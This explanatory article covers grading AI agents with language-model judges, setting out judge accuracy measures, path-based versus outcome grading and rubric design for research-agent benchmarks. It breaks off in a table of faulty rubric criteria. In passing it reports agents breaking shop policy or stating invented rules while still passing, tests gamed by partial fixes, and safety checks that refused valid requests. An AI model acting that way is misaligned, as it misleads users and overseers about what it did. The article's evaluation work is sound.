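# Grading AI agents with language-model judges: rubrics, single judges and panels, and known biases

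## What a language-model judge is and how its accuracy is measured

A language-model judge is a language model that grades the work of another model or agent. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An evaluator gives the judge a piece of work and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and the judge returns a verdict on one criterion or on the whole piece. The practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It took its present form in 2023 as a way to grade chatbot answers, and developers now also use it to grade AI agents, whose work is longer and harder to check.

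An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, choosing each step based on what it has found so far. The tools might be a search engine, a browser, a code editor or an airline's booking system. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 Anthropic engineering post, describes an agent that searches the web and writes cited reports. One small task mentioned in the post is to name the drug companies with the three largest research and development budgets.

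A trial is one attempt at that task. In one trial, the agent might search for a ranking, reject it as unreliable, open several annual reports, convert a figure from Swiss francs and write a page naming three companies, with links. The full record of a trial is its trajectory. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) represents a web agent's trajectory as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where each o is what the browser shows at that point, r is the agent's reasoning, and a is the action that leads to the next o.

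The outcome is what the run produced. For the drug-company question, that is the report. For an agent that acts on the world, it is the state the agent left behind, which may differ from the agent's own account of it. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends its trajectory by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

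### Code, models and people as graders

A code grader is an ordinary program with fixed checks. It can run software tests, look for the reservation in the database or compare a number with the expected one. It is fast, cheap and consistent, but it can reject correct work in a form that nobody planned for. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the grading and the tasks were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive set-up.

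Lù and colleagues measured how common such misses are. They had experts label 1,302 web-agent trajectories and compared those labels with the verdicts of five benchmarks' official code graders and a dozen language-model judges. The code graders passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts called successful. The GPT-4o judge, the best of the model judges by a combined score, passed 83.1%. But only 69.8% of all the runs it passed were successful, compared with 83.8% for the code graders. At least with the models of early 2025, then, language-model judges were too lenient, while the code graders were too strict.

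People can check anything they understand, including whether a report misses the point of the question, and their labels are the usual standard for measuring the other two kinds of grader. But human grading is slow and expensive. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 hours of skilled labour to label 2,458 output-criterion pairs, at an estimated cost of roughly $24,500. Few teams can pay for that each time they change a prompt, so they mostly have people grade a sample and use those labels to check the judge.

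Code that searches a report for the three company names can misgrade answers to the drug-company question. Suppose one of the names is Merck & Co. That company trades as MSD outside the United States and Canada, and a separate German company is also called Merck, so a search for "Merck" can miss the right firm and accept the wrong one. It will also pass a report that mentions Merck only to rule it out. A programmer could fix each of these problems, but such fixes aren't enough to check whether the budgets all refer to the same year, or whether the report explains why two published rankings disagree, because a good report can meet those requirements in any number of wordings. Anthropic turned to a judge because research outputs are free-form text and rarely have a single correct answer.

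### What goes into a judge call and what comes out

Peng and colleagues print their short prompts in full. To grade a research report, the judge receives the original question, the report and one criterion, which might be "names the three companies with the largest research budgets in the last full financial year". The judge must answer "yes" if the report conveys the content of the criterion, in any wording, and "no" if it covers the content only in part. The reply must begin with the yes or no, followed by a brief justification.

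For coding agents, the same researchers give the judge the whole trajectory, including tool calls and their results, because many of their criteria concern how the agent works, such as whether it obeys a project's rules. The coding trajectories average 49,400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with 7,100 for the research reports.

An evaluator who knows the right answer can add it to the judge's prompt as a reference. The judge then has to compare two texts, which is easier than knowing the subject. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut that to 6. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call and then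 added its solution to the judging prompt, the failures fell to 3. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems on its own, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it.

A judge's output depends on what it is asked to return. The judge for Anthropic's research agent returned a score between 0.0 and 1.0 and a pass or fail. Anthropic also recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" instead of guessing when it doesn't have enough information.

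### Scores, pairs and yes-or-no verdicts

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to score machine-written summaries and dialogue, one answer at a time, on a scale. The prompt described the task and a criterion, such as coherence, scored from 1 to 5. The model first wrote its own list of evaluation steps, then filled in a form with a score. With GPT-4, the scores for news summaries had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings (1 would mean the same ranking, 0 no relation), compared with 0.474 for the best earlier method.

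The scores tended to bunch on one digit, often 3, so Liu and colleagues weighted each possible score by the probability that the model gave it: score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ. If the model assigns 60% to a 3, 30% to a 4 and 10% to a 2, the result is 3.2. This separates answers that would otherwise tie, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough.

Zheng and colleagues, who gave the method its name, mainly had the judge choose between two answers. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and picked the better one or declared a tie. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. This result did much to gain the method acceptance.

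Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring each one, but the number of pairs grows quickly as agents are added. Ten agents make 45 pairs for every question, or 90 comparisons if the evaluator shows each pair in both orders, a common precaution because judges tend to favour one position. A comparison also only ranks the answers relative to each other, so one of two reports can win even if both name the wrong three companies.

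Peng and colleagues study yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria, and most of the evidence on long agent output comes in this form. They chose this format because people can reproduce a yes-or-no verdict, whereas a scale requires agreement on what each point means. The verdicts are coarse, however, because a report with two of the three companies right fails the criterion just as a report with none right does, unless the rubric has a separate criterion for each company.

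### Error rates, balanced accuracy and kappa

To measure a judge's accuracy, evaluators collect human labels for a set of work and run the judge on the same set. The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which the judge and the human labelers reach the same verdict. This measure can be very misleading when most of the work is good.

Suppose an agent attempts the drug-company question 100 times, and people pass 90 of the reports and fail 10. One judge checks each report with some care, while another passes every report.

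| | Judge that checks | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Successful reports passed | 81 | 90 |
| Successful reports failed (false fails) | 9 | 0 |
| Failed reports passed (false passes) | 2 | 10 |
| Failed reports failed | 8 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 89% | 90% |
| False-pass rate | 20% | 100% |
| False-fail rate | 10% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0 |

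The useless judge has the higher raw agreement. The false-pass rate reveals the problem because it counts only failed work, measuring the share of the 10 failed reports that the judge passed. The false-fail rate is the share of the 90 successful reports that the judge failed. Precision, the share of passed reports that deserved to pass, is less helpful here because it is 98% for the first judge (81 of 83) and still looks high for the second, at 90%.

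Balanced accuracy combines the two error rates into one number. It is the average of the share of successes the judge passes and the share of failures it fails, here (90% + 80%) / 2 = 85%. A judge that always gives the same verdict gets 50%, whatever the mix of successes and failures. In Peng and colleagues' coding set, 698 criteria are satisfied and 145 are not, so a judge that always answered "yes" would get 83% raw agreement, which is why they report balanced accuracy.

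*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between two real judges that depended on the measure used. The judges graded 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained a safety violation. The first judge missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second missed 36 and raised 69. The second judge had higher raw agreement (90% versus 85%), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (81% versus 75%).

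Their argument for the measure starts from what judges are for, which is usually to compare systems. If an agent's true success rate is x, the judge will report

reported rate = (share of successes passed) × x + (false-pass rate) × (1 − x).

The measured difference between two agents' success rates is therefore the true difference multiplied by the share of successes the judge passes minus its false-pass rate. This factor equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. For the judge that checks, it is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7. For the judge that passes everything, it is zero, because every agent gets a perfect score. The calculation assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both agents. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, so an evaluator who is more concerned about false passes should look at the two rates separately.

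Cohen's kappa takes another route and asks how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Chance here means two graders who hand out verdicts blindly but keep their own totals. In the example the people pass 90% of reports and the checking judge passes 83%. Blind grading would have them both pass a report 0.90 × 0.83 = 74.7% of the time and both fail it 0.10 × 0.17 = 1.7% of the time, so chance agreement is 76.4%. Then

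kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be much lower than raw agreement. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59, because one rating dominated.

Kappa's own defect is that it changes with the mix of work even when the judge doesn't change. With its error rates fixed at 20% and 10%, the checking judge has a kappa of 0.70 if half the reports are successful, 0.53 if 90% are, and 0.21 if 98% are, while its balanced accuracy stays at 85%. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, encountered it on rating scales where nearly all items got the same rating, and notes that kappa can then vary widely and even turn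 negative. Kappas from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless the share of good work is similar.

Measured agreement also depends on which cases are counted. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on the MT-Bench comparisons. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% raw agreement with people and a kappa of 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to kappa's correction for chance agreement, but the raw figure also leaves out every pair that people called a tie. On an even two-way choice, correcting for chance alone would turn 84.9% agreement into a kappa of about 0.70. In the original MT-Bench result, counting ties lowers GPT-4's agreement with people from 85% to 66%, and people's agreement with one another from 81% to 63%.

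All these measures treat the human labels as correct. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) question that assumption in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. On hard comparisons, human graders contradicted themselves on about a third of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped. Labels are more reliable when the questions are narrower and disagreements are reviewed. Peng and colleagues had two groups label every criterion independently. The groups agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers resolved each disagreement by going back to the evidence. Measured against the resolved labels, the two groups had balanced accuracies of 95.4% and 93.6% on research reports, and 94.8% and 86.2% on coding trajectories. A judge that scores in the low nineties on the same reports is therefore close to the accuracy of careful human graders.

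## Why agents cannot be graded by the steps they take

Path-based grading, a method used for ordinary software, fails many agent runs that did the job. An evaluator lists the steps that a correct run should take, which for an agent are its tool calls, and a program compares each run with the list. This method needs no judge, so it avoids the expense of checking one against human labels, and it always gives the same run the same score.

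### Scoring a run against a reference path

Suppose an evaluator answers the drug-company question once by hand and saves the tool calls as a reference. The agent then makes different calls and names the right three companies.

| Call | Reference | Agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Search |
| 2 | Open company A's annual report | Search again |
| 3 | Open company B's annual report | Open an industry database |
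| 4 | Open company C's annual report | Open company A's annual report |

Exact match requires the two sequences to be identical, so the run scores 0. Order-preserving match is more lenient, since it allows extra calls in between as long as every reference call appears in the right order. The run still scores 0, because the agent never opened two of the reports. Precision and recall ignore order and count the calls that the two lists share, here one search and one report:

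precision = shared calls / calls in the run = 2/4 = 0.5

recall = shared calls / calls in the reference = 2/4 = 0.5

*AuditKIT* (2026) describes a software library that computes such scores by pairing the calls one to one, so the second search can't also count as a match for the reference's only search. The evaluator still has to decide when two calls are the same. The 0.5 above comes from accepting any search but requiring the same page. If the search terms must also be identical, and the agent worded its searches differently, only the report matches and both scores fall to 0.25. If only the tool's name has to match, opening the database counts as opening a report, and both scores rise to 0.75. All three rules give the agent less than full marks, even though its answer was right. An agent that made exactly the four reference calls and then misread a table would get full marks for a wrong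 answer.

In practice, too, an agent's path score doesn't always agree with whether its answer is right. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, tested ten models on requests that each require a known set of tools, drawn from 1,228 tools. They removed duplicate tools, such as several flight-search services, so that the paths could be scored. Their exact-match measure checks tool names, and a judge compares the final answer with the correct one.

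On plainly worded requests with independent calls, Claude 4 used exactly the reference tools in 84.6% of runs and answered correctly in 90.5%, so at least 5.9% of its runs were right without matching the reference. On vaguer versions of the requests, GPT-5 mini matched the reference in 15.5% of runs and answered correctly in 38.0%, so at least 22.5% of its runs were right without matching. Some of those answers may have come from what the model already knew, which is one of the reasons He and colleagues give for checking tool use. On tasks where each call depends on an earlier one, Qwen3 matched the reference in 82.4% of runs but answered correctly in only 79.1%, so at least 3.3% of its runs used the right tools and still failed.

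*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out that TRAJECT-Bench mostly has models predict all their tool calls at once, with every tool described in the prompt. An agent that reacts to each result has more chances to leave the reference path, so these figures may understate the problem.

### Why successful runs take different routes

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so two trials of the same task can start with different searches. These return different pages, and the agent chooses its next step based on what it finds, so a small difference at the start can grow. The same search may also return different pages a month later. Different tools can also find the same information. For example, an agent can find a research budget in an annual report, a stock-exchange filing or an industry database.

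Parallel work adds another source of variation. In Anthropic's research agent, a lead agent starts three to five sub-agents to work on different parts of the question at the same time, and each calls three or more tools in parallel. The order of the calls in the log can then depend on which page loads first. Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that one agent might search three sources and another ten, that both routes can be valid, and that evaluators often don't know the right steps in advance. In its later guide to evaluating agents, Anthropic calls checks on the order of tool calls "too rigid" because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate.

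Even runs that gather the same information can look different. *EnvFactory* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, notes that two runs may do lookups in a different order or set different limits on the number of results.

Evaluators have tried to improve path-based grading by accepting more than one path. *AuditKIT* allows a list of valid paths and scores each run against the one that fits best, but someone has to think of those paths first. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead built its references from coding agents' successful runs, merging several runs of the same task into a branching graph so that a new run could follow any branch. The method required at least five successful runs per task, and 13 of the 60 tasks had fewer. Of the 122 successful runs that scored worst, 15 had taken a valid approach that differed from the known ones.

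*Choosing Before Acting* (2026) gives a GPT-4o judge a reference path and warns that the path isn't the only valid solution. So the judge must decide for itself whether the agent completed the task, using the path only as a hint.

### Grading the outcome

The alternative is to ignore the steps and check the result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for customer-service agents at a simulated airline and online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can use tools to read and change a database but must follow a written policy. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and the customer has instructions, which the agent can't see, to choose whichever saves more money. In the correct final state, the only change to the database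 is that the water bottle is returned.

When the conversation ends, a program computes

reward = r_action × r_output.

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer asked for, in this case the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Each is 0 otherwise, so the agent has to get both right. The agent can look up records in any order and any number of times, because reading doesn't change the database.

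This freedom requires each task to have only one correct final state. If the instructions left out the payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different card in each trial, and the grader would fail a correct refund. Yao and colleagues therefore kept rewriting the instructions until they found no ambiguity. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks it rarely or never passed.

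Comparing the whole database also catches changes that nobody asked for. Graders that check only particular records need separate tests to catch them. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) notes that AppWorld, a benchmark of 750 tasks across nine apps, tests for unintended changes as well as task completion.

An outcome check can still be too rigid. The code graders in the study by Lù and colleagues checked answers, pages and web addresses, not sequences of steps, yet they missed 44% of successful web-agent runs. One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The grader rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the name.

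Such errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks in that study, the experts passed 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's runs and 33.3% of the Qwen2.5-VL agent's. The code graders reversed the order, passing 25.6% and 29.5%. On the same study's trajectories, *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports an average gap of 9.8 percentage points between the code graders' success rates and the experts'.

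Comparing databases doesn't remove the problem. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) checked final-state grading on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, against human labels for 120 conversations. The grading matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in an estimated 81.8% of cases. It wrongly failed the agent in 11.2% of all conversations and wrongly passed it in 7.0%. Im was one of the two labelers, though neither saw the graders' verdicts.

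Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 112 τ²-bench runs by Kimi K2.6 and found eight false fails and three false passes. In one of the false fails, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked for the cost of the remaining flights. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader checked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In one of the false passes, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without returning anything. The run passed because the grader checked for an unchanged database.

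Across the four benchmarks in this audit, the official verdict was wrong in 92 of 496 runs, or 18.5%. LiveMCPBench, which uses a language-model judge, had the highest error rate, at 30.5%. Replacing code with a judge therefore doesn't by itself make grading reliable.

Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task because, according to Anthropic, it found a loophole in the airline's policy and came up with a better solution for the customer than the test allowed for. A grader that accepts only one answer will mark a better one as wrong. However, an airline might prefer to close the loophole, so whether the run deserved to pass depends on whether the evaluator puts the customer's interests or the airline's intentions first.

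Anthropic recommends reading the trajectories of failed runs to find such cases. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) partly automates this for the airline tasks in τ-bench. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the trajectory of a failed run, the policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault.

A single check at the end is less useful for long workflows, because it gives no credit for partial success. Anthropic suggests checkpoints, where particular changes to the state should have happened. If an agent has to cancel a booking, issue a refund and book a new flight, an evaluator might check that the old booking is gone, that the refund matches the fare and that the new booking exists, and give partial credit for each.

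Checkpoints that are too strict can cause the same problems as path matching. If the policy lets the agent book the new flight before cancelling the old one, a checkpoint that requires the cancellation first will fail valid runs. Agents also need time to correct their mistakes. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that some runs on BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, failed because the test ended before the agent could correct itself.

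A research agent usually leaves no database behind, so an evaluator has to grade the text of its report instead.

### What the path can still reveal

A correct outcome can come from bad work. Sahoo and colleagues call this a "lucky pass" and found it in 10.7% of 1,136 successful coding runs, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. In about a third of the lucky passes, the agent made only a partial fix, and the tests were too weak to catch it. In another third, it tried one thing after another until something worked. The 10.7% depends on where the researchers set the cutoff on their quality score, and it would be 9.4% without the 15 runs that took an unusual but valid approach. A research agent can be lucky in a similar way, by naming the right three companies from memory and linking to reports it never opened.

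An agent can also break a rule and still reach the correct final state. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database correct. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to search successful τ-bench runs for this and other kinds of violation. It found at least one in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and in as many as 78% of Mistral Large 3's. When only successes without violations were counted, Mistral Large 3's success rate on the shop tasks fell from 68% to 16%, putting it behind Kimi K2 Thinking, which fell from 61% to 27%.

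The researchers checked all 131 airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. But they counted every violation as equally serious, and many were false statements, such as a wrong price or an invented rule, rather than forbidden actions.

A correct outcome also conceals waste. Early versions of Anthropic's research agent sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. A model described by He and colleagues needed information about Zurich's airport but also requested the codes of every airport in the database. In the coding study, some agents kept repeating an action without working out why it had failed. Each of these episodes wasted an average of 11.4 steps in the lucky passes and 2.7 in the best runs. An evaluator who pays for every call may want to penalise such waste even when the answer is right.

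The trajectory helps explain why a run failed. When users complained that Anthropic's agent missed obvious information, the company's engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor choices of source or broken tools until they recorded full trajectories. Im tested safety checks meant to stop agents from making forbidden database changes, and found no significant reduction in such changes. The trajectories pointed to a likely cause. The checks relied on a summary that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so they rejected valid requests.

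### Requiring or forbidding a step

An evaluator can test for all of this without writing out a path, by using criteria that each constrain one aspect of the run.

| Constraint | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|
| Required step | The agent opened every page that the report cites. |
| Forbidden step | The agent did not refund more than $100. |
| Order of two steps | The customer confirmed the return before the agent issued it. |
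| Limit | The conversation took no more than ten turns. |

The drug-company run that scored 0 on exact match would meet the criterion about cited pages if its report cited only the database and company A's annual report. A run that opened 20 pages in any order would also meet it if the pages it cited were among those 20.

Anthropic's sample grader for a refund request requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation, in any order. Separate checks test whether the database shows the refund as processed and whether the conversation stayed within ten turns. *τ²-Bench* (2025) also has separate checks for the state of the database, the information given to the customer and any actions that the task requires. A check for a required return would have caught the agent that passed by doing nothing.

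Even a single required step can be too strict if it names a particular tool, because the agent may have another permitted way to get the same result. It is safer to describe what the step must achieve, such as establishing who the customer is. However, checking whether the agent achieved it may require a judge, whereas code can search a log for a tool's name.

Some useful constraints are simple enough to check with code. Im compared whether each task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. This check caught all 11 conversations in which people had identified a forbidden change. Final-state grading also caught all 11, while a GPT-4.1 mini judge that read the conversations passed every one. But the check doesn't test whether an expected change was the right one, and its results matched people's judgments of task correctness less often than final-state grading did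 (76.6% versus 81.8%). It also requires someone to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change.

Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark that combines the two kinds of grader. Code checks the facts first, and a judge then grades only what code can't, such as whether the agent communicated clearly. The judge can't overturn a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 runs, and in the other 19 it failed runs that the experts passed. The approach suits this benchmark because most of its tasks leave something code can inspect, such as a file or a calendar entry, but code can check much less in a research report.

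## How a scoring rubric is written

Code can check little of a research report, so most of the grading depends on the rubric. Anthropic's rubric for its research agent has five criteria, and a judge needs different material to assess each one.

| Criterion | Question | What the judge needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Do the claims match the sources? | The report and the pages the agent read |
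| Citation accuracy | Do the cited pages match the claims? | Each sentence with a link, and the text of the linked page |
| Completeness | Does the report cover everything the question asked for? | The question and the report |
| Source quality | Did the agent use primary sources over weaker secondary ones? | The links, and each page's author, publisher and date |
| Tool efficiency | Did the agent use the right tools a reasonable number of times? | The trajectory |

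A report can pass on factual accuracy and fail on citation accuracy. For example, an agent might correctly state company A's research budget from its annual report, but link to a news story that never mentions the budget. A judge that sees only the finished report can't detect this error, because it sees the link but not the linked page. Completeness is the only one of the five criteria that a judge can assess from the question and the report alone. Anthropic doesn't state which materials its judge received.

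### One rubric for every question, or one for each

The five criteria apply to any research report, so Anthropic could write them once and use them to grade hundreds of reports on its scale from 0.0 to 1.0. Descript, which makes video-editing software, also uses general criteria for its editing agent. According to Anthropic's later guide, the agent should not break anything, should do what the user asked and should do it well. Descript's product team defines the criteria, and people periodically recalibrate the judge.

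A general rubric doesn't specify what a complete answer to the drug-company question contains, so the judge has to work that out to score completeness, and it may apply a different standard to the next report. Anthropic found that scores from this set-up matched human judgments better than those from the others it tried, but it published no figures for this and was grading its own product. Rough scores may have been enough, because early in development a change to the prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. Anthropic started with only about 20 test questions for the same reason.

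The method worked especially well when a question had a clear answer and the judge could check whether the report named the right three companies. A task-specific rubric is a list of such checks, or criteria, for one question, and the judge usually answers yes or no to each. For the drug-company question, the list might include "names companies A, B and C as the three largest spenders in the 2025 financial year" and "gives company A's budget as between $13.4 billion and $13.6 billion". Like a reference answer, these criteria give the judge the facts it needs. But someone has to research every question before the judge can grade any reports, and the list goes out of date when the companies publish new accounts.

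### How ResearchRubrics and DRACO wrote theirs

Two benchmarks of research agents show what this involves.

| | ResearchRubrics | DRACO |
|---|---|---|
| Made by | Mostly Scale AI staff | Perplexity, with one Harvard author |
| Questions | 101, from forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming | 100, from rewritten requests by Perplexity users |
| Criteria | 2,593 (20 to 43 per question) | 3,934 (39 per question on average) |
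| First drafts | People only | Experts with help from a language model |
| Weights | −5 to +5 | −500 to +20 |
| Largest group of criteria | Implicit requirements (39%) | Factual accuracy (52%) |

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per question. One expert drafted each question and its criteria, a colleague sent them back until they were good enough, and another reviewed the result independently. The experts had strong science or engineering backgrounds and were skilled at designing tasks. They did not have to be specialists in the subject of the question, though the writers chose subjects they knew.

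The implicit requirements are things a well-informed reader would expect even though the question doesn't ask for them, such as a medical treatment's side effects. Only 3.5% of the criteria concern references and citations.

Sharma and colleagues tested the 2025 versions of three commercial agents, with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's Deep Research 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Without half credit for criteria that a report partly met, the scores fall to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. Implicit requirements made up 39% of the criteria and 45% to 49% of the failures on an average question, so the agents failed them only somewhat more often than one would expect from their number. The researchers nevertheless take these failures as evidence of a basic weakness in the agents.

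*DRACO* takes its questions from real use of a research agent. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 requests to Perplexity from September and October 2025 in which the user had reacted badly to an earlier reply. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific. For example, a brief query comparing medium-format cameras became a request from a fashion photographer in New York who wanted the total cost over three years. After further filtering, 100 requests remained.

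Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, worked on the rubrics. One specialist spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting each rubric with a language model's help, and another reviewed it. Perplexity's own agent then attempted the question. If it scored above 90%, the question went back to its author as too easy or too leniently graded, which happened to about 45% of the questions. Two more experts did a final review and sent back about 10% of the rubrics.

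This test keeps the benchmark difficult, but it also makes the scores depend partly on how demanding the experts decided to be, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the reports were good enough to use. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Zhong and colleagues had three models grade the same reports against the same rubrics.

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
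|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent (on Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | 50.4% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity's agent (on Claude Opus 4.5) | 67.2% | 43.3% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8% | 42.7% | 70.1% |
| Google's Gemini agent | 59.0% | 37.8% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI's o3 agent | 52.1% | 31.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7% | 31.9% | 58.7% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini agent | 41.9% | 25.3% | 41.7% |

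The top four systems keep their order under every judge, but the order of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 agent depends on the judge. Opus is 5 points behind when the judge is Gemini and 9 points ahead when it is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same company as Opus. Zhong and colleagues still call the whole ranking stable.

Both benchmarks come from companies with an interest in the result. Scale AI had no agent in the comparison, but it sells human-made data to AI developers, so it benefits from the paper's conclusion that automatic methods can't replace expert-written criteria. Perplexity has a more direct interest, since it sells the agent that came first on its own benchmark.

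Some of Perplexity's choices made the benchmark harder for its own agent, such as starting from requests that had gone badly and tightening rubrics on which the agent did well. Others may have helped it. Perplexity wrote the prompt for the plain Claude models and told them to finish with an explanation, an "exact answer" and a confidence level. That format suits a short factual question better than a long report, and it may have lowered Claude's scores for depth and presentation. An earlier version of Perplexity's agent came last of three on ResearchRubrics, but because the agent had changed since then, the change in rank doesn't show that either company favoured itself.

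### From verdicts to a score

Both benchmarks combine the verdicts in nearly the same way. Each criterion has a weight. Most criteria describe something a good report should contain and have positive weights. A penalty criterion describes an error and has a negative weight, so "met" means that the report makes the error. The score is

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met, penalties included) / (sum of the positive weights).

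Here is a small rubric for the drug-company question:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the three right companies | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Gives all three budgets for the 2025 financial year | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| Gives a reason why two published rankings disagree | 4 | No | 0 |
| Predicts future spending without citing a source | −5 | Yes | −5 |

The report gets 10 + 6 − 5 = 11 points out of 20, so its score is 0.55. Without the unsupported prediction, it would have scored 0.80. DRACO raises any negative score to zero.

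The weights are a matter of opinion, so Zhong and colleagues also report the unweighted share of criteria with the desired verdict. In the example, this is two out of four, or 50%. The systems rank in a similar order on both measures.

Half credit also applies to penalties. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a report fully meets a criterion worth 5, misses one worth 3 and partly makes an error with a weight of −4. With half credit, it scores (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375. Without half credit, the researchers count every partly met criterion as unmet, so the penalty disappears and the score rises to 5/8 = 0.625. Dropping half credit therefore makes grading stricter about what a report should contain but more lenient about its errors.

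### Errors that an average hides

A longer list covers more of what makes a report good, but each criterion then counts for less. Suppose the drug-company rubric grows to 30 criteria with positive weights that add up to 100. Naming the right companies is still worth 10, and most of the other criteria concern budgets, dates, links and presentation. A polished report that gets one company wrong might lose those 10 points and another 12 for that company's figures, and score 0.78. A plainer report that names all three companies correctly but explains little might score 0.70, so averaging would rank it below the report with the wrong answer.

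A mandatory criterion is one that a response must meet to pass, whatever its score on everything else. For example, an evaluator might decide that a report fails unless it names the right three companies. A mandatory criterion can also rule out an error, such as advice that would endanger a patient.

Sharma and colleagues label a criterion mandatory if its weight is 4 or 5, positive or negative. They warn that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in the core requirements or just a lack of polish. But their scoring formula lets a report that misses a mandatory criterion make up the lost 4 or 5 points on other criteria, so a reader has to check the mandatory verdicts separately to learn whether the report is acceptable.

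DRACO gets a similar effect in medicine through large penalties, which range from −50 for harmful clinical guidance to −500 for dangerous recommendations. No single criterion adds more than 20 points. If the positive weights add up to 250, one dangerous recommendation reduces the score to zero, however good the rest of the report is. In other fields the penalties are usually between −10 and −25, so with the same positive total, a serious error would usually lower the score by at most 10 percentage points.

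Mandatory criteria also make the judge's mistakes more serious. Suppose a rubric has five of them, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good report on each. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that a good report fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. So it is best to keep the mandatory list short and to check the judge on those criteria first.

### Faulty criteria and their repair

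Even experienced writers produce criteria that a judge can't apply. When Peng and colleagues built their test of judges from existing benchmarks, including ResearchRubrics, they removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. The faults they describe would look like this in the drug-company rubric:

| Faulty criterion | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Names the three companies and links to their annual reports." | It combines two conditions. | Write a separate criterion for each. |
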